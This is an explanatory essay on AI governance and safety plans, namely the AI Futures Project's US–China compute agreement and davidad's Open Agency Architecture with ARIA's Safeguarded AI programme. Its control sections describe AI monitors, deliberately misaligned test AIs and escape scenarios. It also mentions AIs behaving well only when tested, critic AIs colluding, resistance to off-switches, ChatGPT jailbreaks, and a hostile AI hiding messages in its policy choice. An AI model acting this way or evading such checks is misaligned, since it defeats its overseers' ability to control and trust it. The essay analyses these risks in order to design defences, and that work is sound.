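In the scenario, a series of alarming AI systems in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it can't control events while the race continues. Its analysts insist that slowing down alone would give China a dangerous advantage. (A single company can't gain much time alone either. The scenario's forecasters estimated that Anthropic's recent six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.) The president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts because it has similar fears and, being behind, prefers an enforced tie to the outcome it expects otherwise.

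For about six months in 2029, both countries stop AI research that needs large amounts of computing. By 2030 they have the monitoring in place to allow it again. Other countries join in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing, without a single global regulator.

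China may not want this agreement. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and noted that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Leaders of a rising country may not accept extremely invasive inspections to avoid a defeat they don't expect. One of the plan's authors replied that if China catches up, it will have less reason to sign but the United States will have more. This only partly answers the objection, because both countries have to want the agreement at the same time.

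The plan would be no easier to carry out on the American side. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a president cannot simply reorganise the industry and bind the country for a decade, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear the companies' claims. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted the plan because they thought a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies rather than leave them in private hands.

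Kokotajlo's team can reply that it never predicted Washington would behave this well. That answers the reader's doubt better than it answers Friedman's, because even a wise president would need Congress and the courts to cooperate through several later presidencies. Davidad goes further and has concluded that a US–China slowdown is no longer viable.

### What 98.5% coverage means

The two governments begin by ordering the few factories that make advanced AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors to check the other's factories. Existing chips are harder to find. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC.

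Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other side's auditors check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years to get ready. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

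The team estimates that these methods would find 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, it assumes that China has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. In reply to a reader, one of the authors put the hidden stock at about 500,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. The legal projects would therefore have about 200 times as much computing power as the covert one. If 500,000 is 1.5% of China's stock, China would have about 33 million in all.

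Evidence of smuggling suggests that customer records are a weak basis for such a precise figure. Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips were still arriving through routes including university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at about 2.8 million. Of that total, 1.5% is 42,000, and China could hide that many by holding back about one in sixteen of the smuggled chips, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

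However, inspectors can still count smuggled chips if they are in large declared data centres. The scenario can also tolerate a fairly large underestimate of the covert project's size. If China hid all the chips in Epoch's median estimate, the project would be about a third larger than the team assumed, and at the top of Epoch's range it would be about three times larger. The legal projects would still have about 60 times as much computing power. Smuggling between now and 2029 matters more, because those chips will be newer and there may be many more of them.

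A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, and asked why it would need more than ten years when an open race would have taken about one. The main reason given was its lack of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that such a project stays hidden and moves fast enough to win. Another reader objected that China would gain from cheating whatever the outcome, because the agreement slows America. But the agreement also slows China's legal projects. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. The 98.5% figure is best read as "nearly all", since the exact share is unknown.

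### Opening the research

Plan A separates research data centres, which train new models, from those that run approved ones. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, one of its supplements, recommends "total research transparency" for the research data centres. Their code, experiments and documentation would be public, while the models' weights and some of the training data would stay inside. Anyone could buy time in a research data centre and run experiments on the newest models, with the same access as the developer's own staff.

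The main reason for publishing research is to improve regulation. Officials who have to decide whether a new training method is safe would otherwise depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Publication lets academics and rival companies check the evidence for mistakes. It also weakens the motive to race. Many researchers want AIs to keep writing out their reasoning in words so that people can monitor it, but a company may still work on AIs whose reasoning nobody can read, for fear that a rival will do so first. If companies could see and copy each other's research, each would gain much less from trying.

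Total transparency would also let covert projects copy the discoveries. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and auditors released only redacted reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave or send information out. The team still prefers total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. To give those projects less to copy, the two governments would steer companies towards improving their models with more computing power rather than new algorithms.

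The weights would have to stay secret, and the supplement limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take less than twelve days. Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but that would require a much larger model or a much tighter limit. Under the proposed limit, copying would take twenty years only if the model were about 630 terabytes. Everything leaving the centre would also go into a public database, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research data.

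Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, likes the idea but doubts that anyone could impose it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, she points out that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wanted the opposite policy, with criminal penalties for spreading advanced research. The commenter shared MIRI's worry that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One author was open to a stricter plan if there were political will for it, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if inspectors from both governments learned of such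 an algorithm while the public did not. The two governments best able to use the algorithm could then each run it in secret.

### What must be shown before each step

From the early 2030s, both countries raise the ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and everyone in the world can use them. The ceiling depends on what regulators think developers can handle, unlike the fixed compute caps that Aguirre and MIRI propose. Developers make a safety case for their AIs, and the public can examine the evidence.

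Until AIs reach the level of the greatest human experts, the safety case depends mainly on control. A developer has to prove that an AI could not escape or do serious damage even if it had bad intentions. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to people. Human experts, and AIs playing the part of misaligned ones, keep trying to break the data centre's security. Researchers also create misaligned AIs on purpose, under very tight confinement, to see how well they can hack or manipulate people. If an AI began to escape, people would be ready to bargain with it as well as fight it.

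These controls would not contain a superintelligence, so in the mid-2030s the two countries stop raising the capability ceiling when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses.

The weakest part of the process is how governments decide which practices to ban. In general, a practice becomes illegal when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning after release. Such AIs would be very profitable, but they would undermine safety cases that rely on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators approve of the work, while American regulators want to ban it. The US president and Xi Jinping shout and threaten each other on the phone until Xi agrees to a mutual ban.

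*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is just the ordinary use of power with better information. Countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes by rules they have accepted in advance, as they do at the World Trade Organization. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better mechanism, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than none. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to join without knowing how they would settle disputes. The critic's argument is stronger, because the plan's other benefits depend on both governments signing. A tie-breaking vote might not help, since neither government is likely to let a third country cast it.

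### Billions of workers and very little privacy

Companies and governments run millions and eventually billions of these AIs, which soon take over most white-collar work. World output rises about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Citizens receive a dividend tied to the supply of computing power. The dividend begins at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices.

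Growth on this scale could start an arms race of its own. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor.

Some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the danger the plan is meant to avert. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team members were "not exactly de-growthers". Alexander thinks accelerationists should like the plan because it includes cures for cancer by 2035. But he concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI was only going to produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that, in that case, slowing AI would delay useful inventions for no reason.

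The plan also gives governments access to much of private life, because auditors need to see what the chips are doing and, in the scenario, almost everyone uses AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan would let the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide run AIs for consumers without recording what people asked. The equivalent of another 100 million H100s would have a weaker, probabilistic form of this protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. Full privacy would therefore cover about a millionth of the permitted computing power, and only for less capable AIs. The plan also bans new advanced models with public weights, so people could not avoid monitoring by running one themselves.

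One author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AIs and the public would know less about them. The author added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on public weights and with far more private use. This concession makes the original limits hard to defend. It also doesn't fully answer another commenter's objection that the governments carrying out Plan A could agree to leave out the parts that limit their own power. Inspections give each government a way to stop the other from cheating, but citizens have no comparable way to enforce their privacy.

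### If the agreement breaks down

Plan A builds up a huge stock of chips and then relies on governments not to use them in a race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the agreement collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A. This matters little to someone who thinks an ordinary race would almost certainly kill everyone. But if the risk in an ordinary race is only 10%, because a shortage of chips prevents AI from improving itself very quickly, the chips built under Plan A could remove that protection.

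Kokotajlo's team would deal with this through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Either country could then undo the build-up if the other left the agreement.

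The name comes from nuclear deterrence, but the comparison is imperfect. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to identify dangerous AI research. A country whose economy depended less on chips might also destroy everyone's chips to get ahead, and an unstable leader might do it for no good reason.

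Plan S would avoid creating the stockpile. One contributor to the project prefers either Plan S or a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent. One author doubted that intelligence would rise much across the whole population even within 60 years, but agreed that Plan S was a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

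The team prefers a shorter delay mainly because agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and Alexander says the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Covert projects also get closer to success every year, and monitoring becomes less effective as chips and algorithms improve. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent. He concludes that governments have one or two decades to get what they need from the agreement.

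### The handover in 2040

While the ceiling stays at the human level, the AIs work on alignment. This research is meant to make AIs trustworthy, but people need trustworthy AIs to do it. Under Plan A, people would therefore keep the AIs under strict control at first, use the early results to make them more reliable, and then trust them with more of the work. The best outcome would be a new kind of AI built on mathematics that lets people prove things about its behaviour.

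Once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Politicians still make everyday decisions, but an AI that is not yet superintelligent has the final say over nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them in a coup. The handover is meant to remove the dangers of waiting, because an aligned AI would not break the agreement or start a war.

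Superintelligence has a separate, higher exit condition: a method of alignment that will provably work for a system much more capable than any human. In the scenario, the AIs begin improving themselves rapidly soon after the handover in 2040. Alexander says this timing is only for the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure, people should let them take that long.

Alexander gives no test for either condition, and does not explain how certain people have to be or how two rival governments would agree that they had reached that point. By then, most of the evidence about alignment will have come from AIs, including some that people are deciding whether to trust. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that humanity would still have a choice about handing over power after years of living with millions of human-level AIs. The team would presumably reply that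 the controls keep that choice open, which makes them the most important part of the plan to test before 2035.

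## Open Agency Architecture: how davidad's design would keep a powerful AI to a checked task

Under Plan A, people would hand over much of their authority once they were very certain that their AIs were aligned. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which davidad posted in December 2022, describes a design that requires much less trust. A very capable AI would search for a plan to do one limited job that would end the acute risk period, and nobody would carry out the plan without a mathematical proof that it stayed within limits people had written down. Davidad postponed the harder problem of building an AI that humanity would be happy to defer to forever.

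He would have preferred a way to trust AIs as "virtuous moral agents", but he feared that someone would build AGI before anyone found one. His interim phase therefore begins with the use of a dangerous AI, where ControlAI's and MIRI's begin with a ban. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad explained that he wanted to contain the AI's power and limit its use, without making the AI itself weak. He still wanted worldwide limits on computing power, to stop anyone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first. (He later turned the draft into a British government research programme, and has since changed his mind about parts of the strategy.)

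### Drexler's division of roles

Davidad took the name and many of the broad ideas from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, according to *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* starts from the usual picture of a dangerous AI as a single agent that has its own goals, makes plans that people may be unable to read, and carries them out itself. Drexler would split those roles between people and separate AI systems. People give a goal to several AI models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans, people choose one with their help, and separate agents carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Similarly, when a city builds a bridge, the firm that draws up the plans doesn't also approve them, pour the concrete and audit the accounts.

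Drexler notes that a model of any capability could fill any of the roles. The safety comes from keeping the proposer away from the controls. One commenter doubted that this was enough, because parts that are each mostly aligned can still behave badly together, for instance if every part pushes for a larger budget. Critics that are themselves AIs might also miss a flaw or collude to hide it. Davidad kept Drexler's division of roles but wanted a proof to replace most of the critics' work.

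### From a world model to a deployed policy

The AI searches for a policy, a rule that determines what to do next from what the system has observed so far. Davidad separated this search from describing the world and from carrying out the policy. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go and other games, has a similar division, since it learns a model of the game and plans with it. But davidad's design requires a model that people can read, which MuZero's is not.

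A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how some part of the world behaves. AI "modellers" would draft it from data and the scientific literature, and human experts would review it line by line, as programmers review each other's code. It would cover several scales. A model of a robot in a room can usually leave out molecules, but if someone there is running a chemistry experiment, it needs enough chemistry to predict an explosion. Some modellers would look for events that the draft allows but people would find very surprising, since these may reveal mistakes. Where scientists disagree, the model would include the competing theories.

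Other AIs, the "elicitors", would help stakeholders write down what they want, and what they refuse to accept, in the model's formal language. Most of these requirements would be prohibitions. Davidad hoped to express many of them as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. That rule would cover violence and pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but not cancer, which develops inside it, so people probably couldn't use the system to cure cancer. The elicitors would also search for outcomes that satisfy every written requirement but that people would still hate, to find what the list had left out.

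An AI would then train inside the world model by trial and error, while a simulator exposed it to the worst events the model allowed. The AI would produce several policies, because stakeholders want different things. An algorithm would pick a compromise that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off.

Next, a model checker, a program that works through the behaviour the world model allows, has to prove a limit on how likely the policy is to break each requirement. Finding the proof may require a superhuman AI, but a small program that engineers have verified can check it. The AI can save time by suggesting where the checker should look first. A malicious suggestion would waste time, but it couldn't make the checker accept a false proof. The stakeholders then compare the policy with what would probably happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it.

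The deployed policy mostly delegates narrow tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot arm, to short-lived agents. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a policy that lasts a week and agents that last a minute. An agent that runs past its deadline gets negative reward, so it has a reason to finish and shut down. Davidad preferred this timer to an off-switch because an AI pursuing a goal generally has a reason to stop people from switching it off. When the time runs out, people can change the requirements and start again.

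### Two policies for a power grid

Davidad wanted the world model to distinguish uncertainty with known odds, such as the roll of a fair die, from uncertainty with unknown odds, such as whether a city will obey an emergency request it has never received before. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Davidad would represent it with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making, uses similar sets.

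Suppose that an AI has found two policies for running a power grid through a week-long heatwave, during which the operators will ask households to use less electricity. The world model contains one theory in which people comply and another in which they ignore the request. These are the (invented) chances of a major blackout:

| | People comply | People ignore the request | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
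| Policy A | 0.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Policy B | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A planner who used ordinary probabilities would have to estimate how likely people are to ignore the request. If the estimate is 10%, policy A has a 0.68% chance of a blackout and policy B a 1.26% chance, so the planner picks A. The planner would keep choosing A until the estimate reached about 24%. Davidad's approach requires no such estimate. The operators compare each policy's highest chance of a blackout under any theory in the set, and so choose B. The set also contains every mixture of the two theories, but the chance of a blackout under a mixture can't be higher than under the worse of the two, so the operators only need to check the two theories themselves.

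The cautious choice is worse if people do comply, because B is then six times as likely as A to cause a blackout. The result also depends on which theories the modellers include in the set. If they add one in which every power station fails at once, no policy passes. If they leave out the one in which people ignore the request, A passes with a valid proof that doesn't cover that possibility. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the design depended heavily on getting this balance right. The set has to be narrow enough for some useful policy to pass, but wide enough that a harmful one fails under at least one theory. Soares argued that if this is possible, there should be a tiny example in which it visibly works, and davidad agreed.

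Davidad would also cap the score. If the target is a 98% chance of avoiding a blackout, B meets it even in the worst case, and a higher chance wouldn't raise its score. Without a cap, an AI could always raise its score slightly by taking control of more power stations, and eventually of the households.

Another rule would penalise a policy for pushing the world away from the course it would have taken without a powerful AI. On its own, this rule could backfire because the AI might force people to behave as forecast. Davidad proposed building few assumptions about human behaviour into the model, so that leaving people alone is the best way to keep the worst-case change small. A commenter asked how he would define the amount of change, since everything an AI does has small effects that spread unpredictably. Another reader replied but didn't give a definition.

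### The four hypotheses

Davidad thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true. If one was false, he expected people to find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

The first hypothesis, scientific sufficiency, is that people and AIs can build a world model accurate enough to plan an end to the acute risk period, and that some group of people can understand all of it. According to Kolly and Segerie, the model could leave out physics below the level of quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the check would be cautious enough to avoid exotic physics experiments. But nobody can simulate even one room molecule by molecule, and it is unclear how much of the biosphere and civilisation the model would need to include. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop infra-Bayesianism, said that only three people fully understood her main work on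 it, which is a problem for a model that many experts have to review. Davidad expected the project to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation found that very implausible. If the hypothesis is false, the model will predict badly, run too slowly, or be understandable only to the AIs that wrote it.

For deontic sufficiency, there has to be a list of requirements that people can understand, that some policy can satisfy, and that makes an existential catastrophe very unlikely if satisfied. Davidad compared this to protecting hearing, where a person who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The list could fail by having a gap, or by being so strict that no policy passes. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep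 people safe for a few weeks. But his original post allowed the top-level policy to run for decades, and Kolly and Segerie considered a partial list much riskier over that length of time.

The third hypothesis is that model checking becomes feasible soon enough to matter. Kolly and Segerie note that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, but for AIs that learn to act, model checking still worked only in simple environments. A commenter on davidad's list argued that the real world has far too many possible states, so the checker would have to skip some or merge similar ones, and the result would depend on how well it merged them. Davidad agreed that greater precision takes more computing time, but said that a checker can still prove a true bound in finite time. If the bound is useless, such as a proof that the chance of catastrophe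 is below 40%, nobody deploys the policy.

Davidad was most confident of the fourth claim, time-bounded optimisation, which holds that training can produce agents that perform well within a deadline and avoid lock-in. It fails if an agent's effects outlast the agent. An agent could release a self-copying machine within a week, so the deadline helps only if the requirements also forbid lasting effects of that kind.

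If the third hypothesis failed, the plan would indeed flop, because nothing is deployed without a proof. Failures of the first two are more worrying, because a gap in the world model or the requirements doesn't prevent a proof. It may even make one easier to find, since there is one less danger to rule out. The checker wouldn't detect the gap, though human reviewers or adversarial tests might reveal it in time.

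### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), davidad and sixteen co-authors turned the core of the design into a general framework. The paper calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification (the formal requirements) and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification in the world model, a proven upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate that is sure to become accurate with enough computing.

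They argued that testing alone can't provide this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

The paper ranks each of the three parts by rigour. World models, for example, range from no model at all, to a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, to formal simplifications of the laws of physics. Davidad's original design would rank fairly high on each scale, with a model that experts audit, requirements that people write with AI help, and a proven bound. Most of the paper's applications are more modest, such as translating old software into a safer programming language with a proof that it still does the same thing, or running a data centre so that nobody can exceed a compute cap.

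Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. If each step is an hour and *ε* is one in 10,000, the minimum probability of safety is 98.3% after a week but only about 42% after a year. Many errors would do no harm, so the real probabilities could be higher, but these minimums are a good argument for running a policy for weeks rather than decades.

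Someone would still have to find out what *ε* is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent work in which AIs learned world models with a measurable error. This is a start, but error is far easier to measure in a model of one environment than in a model of human society.

### An AGI in the middle of the design

Soares summarised part of the plan using the example of putting two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, but not their molecules, on a plate and doing nothing else of consequence. People would write a logical statement whose proof contained a policy for doing this. He thought this had two obvious difficulties: finding such a policy is essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI, and an AI clever enough to find it is also clever enough to find holes in the statement.

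He had made a related complaint about Drexler's approach. He argued that if engineers split an AI into separate services, either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains an AGI, which engineers still have to align. Davidad accepted that his planning stage would contain an AGI, but replied that nothing leaves that stage without passing the check. The check would reject a harmful policy if the specification forbids the harm, whether the AI proposed it because it is deceptive or because it learned the wrong goal in training.

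Safety then depends on the specification and the container rather than on the AI's motives. A hostile AI could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable policies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by Nora Ammann, one of davidad's co-authors, proposes requiring a proof that only one solution exists. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, people could limit the number of choices. An AI that picks one of 1,024 acceptable policies can convey ten bits. But a power grid has an enormous number of acceptable policies, so the operators would need a very precise rule for which one is best. Davidad would also limit how complex a policy may be and run the AI only on software that engineers had formally verified against hacking.

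Soares later said he was sceptical of davidad's technical hopes, but thought davidad was unusual in having both those hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they worked out.

### Proofs about a model, accidents in the world

Most published criticism concerns the gap between the world model and the real world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only a fifth of the risk to software.

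Dickson thinks the models needed to guard against the worst AI threats are far out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs well before it helped much with modelling. AI has produced proofs this year, so the part of his forecast about proofs has come true.

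Ammann replied that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting what the temperature will be. To show that a virus can't infect people, someone could check its proteins instead of simulating a body, and reject the virus if any protein might let it into a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but she considers that acceptable.

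Her reply is convincing where a simple limit separates safe from unsafe, as it often does in engineering. It is less convincing where the harm depends on what particular people decide, and Ammann agrees. She would not use the method for chatbots but recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. Securing these systems would be valuable, but it is much less ambitious than planning to end the acute risk period.

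Dickson also attacks claims that davidad didn't make. He writes that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%, but davidad and his colleagues allow for probabilities. His criticism is fairer when applied to *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. But Omohundro has said that he and Tegmark never proposed predicting which DNA is harmful, and that a DNA-printing machine would instead refuse any sequence not on a list approved by a safety board.

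Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Davidad once made the same criticism of the AI researcher Stuart Russell, but came to think that people could make good enough models. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI is dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, and that such planning would be evidence that accurate models are possible.

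That last argument shows that an accurate model could exist inside an AI, but davidad needs one that people can read. He thinks this is feasible because rules are often much simpler than good play. The rules of Go, for example, are easy to learn, but nobody fully understands how the best programs win. The rules of chemistry, ecology and human society are much longer, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety as a research area, describes such models as still "challenging to construct".

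Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a simpler, more conservative controller when they diverge. This makes the checker's job easier, because it only has to prove that the backup controller could still recover the system over the next couple of steps. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and the monitor detects when it isn't. His other charge, that the approach is "vaporware", was harder to answer. A defender pointed out that the 2024 paper was less than a year old. But Segerie, reviewing davidad's plan two years after helping to explain it, said his biggest concern was the complete lack of prototypes. Nobody had produced the toy version of Super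 Mario that the explanation had suggested as an early test.

### Can anyone audit the specification?

Davidad himself raised the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long, so it might be better to ask them directly whether a plan seems good. He answered that human judgement is inconsistent and that a superintelligence could learn to fool it. People can check a specification more easily than a plan, because requirements are usually much simpler than blueprints. He compared the specification to laws, which have reduced harm by drawing clear lines around things that are definitely bad. He also pointed to Google's code, which runs to billions of lines, each reviewed by at least three people.

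The Google comparison is encouraging about scale but not about errors. Programmers fix many bugs after releasing their software, whereas a bad enough error in this specification might leave nobody to fix it. AI assistants could help, but davidad warned that people must not let an AI's summary replace their own understanding of the formal text. A proof gives false assurance if the requirements it relies on were mistranslated. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AIs translate ordinary language into formal requirements, the result usually has correct grammar but often the wrong meaning.

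Some harms may be impossible to specify in advance. A commenter on davidad's list gave the example of AI-generated arguments so persuasive that they drive people effectively insane. To forbid these, the specification would need to distinguish good persuasion from bad, which philosophers haven't managed to do. Davidad replied that the superintelligence would never argue with anyone about values. It would only submit a policy and a proof, and people would write the specification with help from AIs no smarter than themselves. The search would also have little to exploit, because the world model would contain very little about how people respond to language. He conceded that someone could deliberately add a detailed model of the human nervous system, but considered that misuse for governments to prevent.

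Two mathematical results limit what verification can do in general. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves the claim in its title, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a similar limit that no amount of computing power can remove. Neither result rules out davidad's design, because it needs to find only one policy that is both useful and provably safe, even if it rejects many other safe policies.

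### The problem left for later

Davidad didn't object to the charge that his design avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is building a system humanity could defer to forever. He called the design a compromise, made because time was short and theory was progressing too slowly. One commenter thought he had conceded too much. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains enough new understanding to do something impressive in the real world without killing everyone, which davidad's system would also have to do. Davidad replied that the world model would mostly organise existing science, and that the superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, where the checker could examine the result.

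The plan also leaves political questions open. Kolly and Segerie expected that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year during the work, and asked who the stakeholders would be and how much weight each would get. Davidad proposed to judge any compromise against what would happen if one stakeholder, picked at random, decided everything. A commenter pointed out that this gives great bargaining power to a few fanatics who want an AI to torture heretics, because everyone else would concede a lot to avoid the risk of one of them being picked. The prohibition on crossing people's boundaries would rule out the torture, unless the fanatics could bargain it away.

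"More ambitious value learning" is about as vague an exit condition as ControlAI's mature science of intelligence. Davidad gives no test for when people have solved the harder problem. The timer forces the stakeholders to decide at the end of each deployment whether to renew it, but they may not feel free to say no. If the stopgap prevents others from building a dangerous AI, switching it off restarts the acute risk period, so the stakeholders could keep renewing it as long as the harder problem remained unsolved.

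## What became of the Open Agency Architecture

In 2024 davidad began trying to turn his design into working tools at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. His programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA has since cancelled two of the programme's planned stages, and davidad has handed it over to Nora Ammann. He still thinks the technology can work, but he no longer believes the world will agree to use it.

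### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the aim as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AIs within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

- Scaffolding would provide a common mathematical language for world models and safety requirements, and software to check proofs written in it.
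- Machine learning would use the best available AI to help experts write the world models, and to train autonomous systems that people could verify.
- Applications would try out the method in real industries.

Nine British teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the programme's teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

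This is a much smaller job than ending the acute risk period, which was the purpose of davidad's 2022 design. ARIA hoped to get from the smaller job to the larger one by persuasion. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (ARIA's term for a statement of aims), that the original idea was to show that AI could be valuable in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. That would help build a consensus that nobody should deploy powerful AI except through a gatekeeper.

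Developing the common language was a large research project. A power grid, for example, combines continuous physics, switches that are on or off, random weather and sometimes neural networks, and each has its own branch of mathematics. ARIA funded about twenty teams to work on the theory, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy. The mathematician John Baez, whose own work the project uses, reported in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that davidad had recently cut all but a few teams from the main project. The remaining teams would build the core software, develop a general theory of how systems fit together from smaller parts, and try it on examples. They were due to finish a 300-page account of the theory by September 2026.

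### Why ARIA dropped the machine-learning team

Eight days after Baez's post, ARIA announced that it would not fund the specialised machine-learning team either. It had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to adapt AI models to the programme's tools.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon gain many of the skills the team was supposed to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably reject them all. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and davidad quickly agreed. AI's results in mathematics since then suggest he was right about the models.

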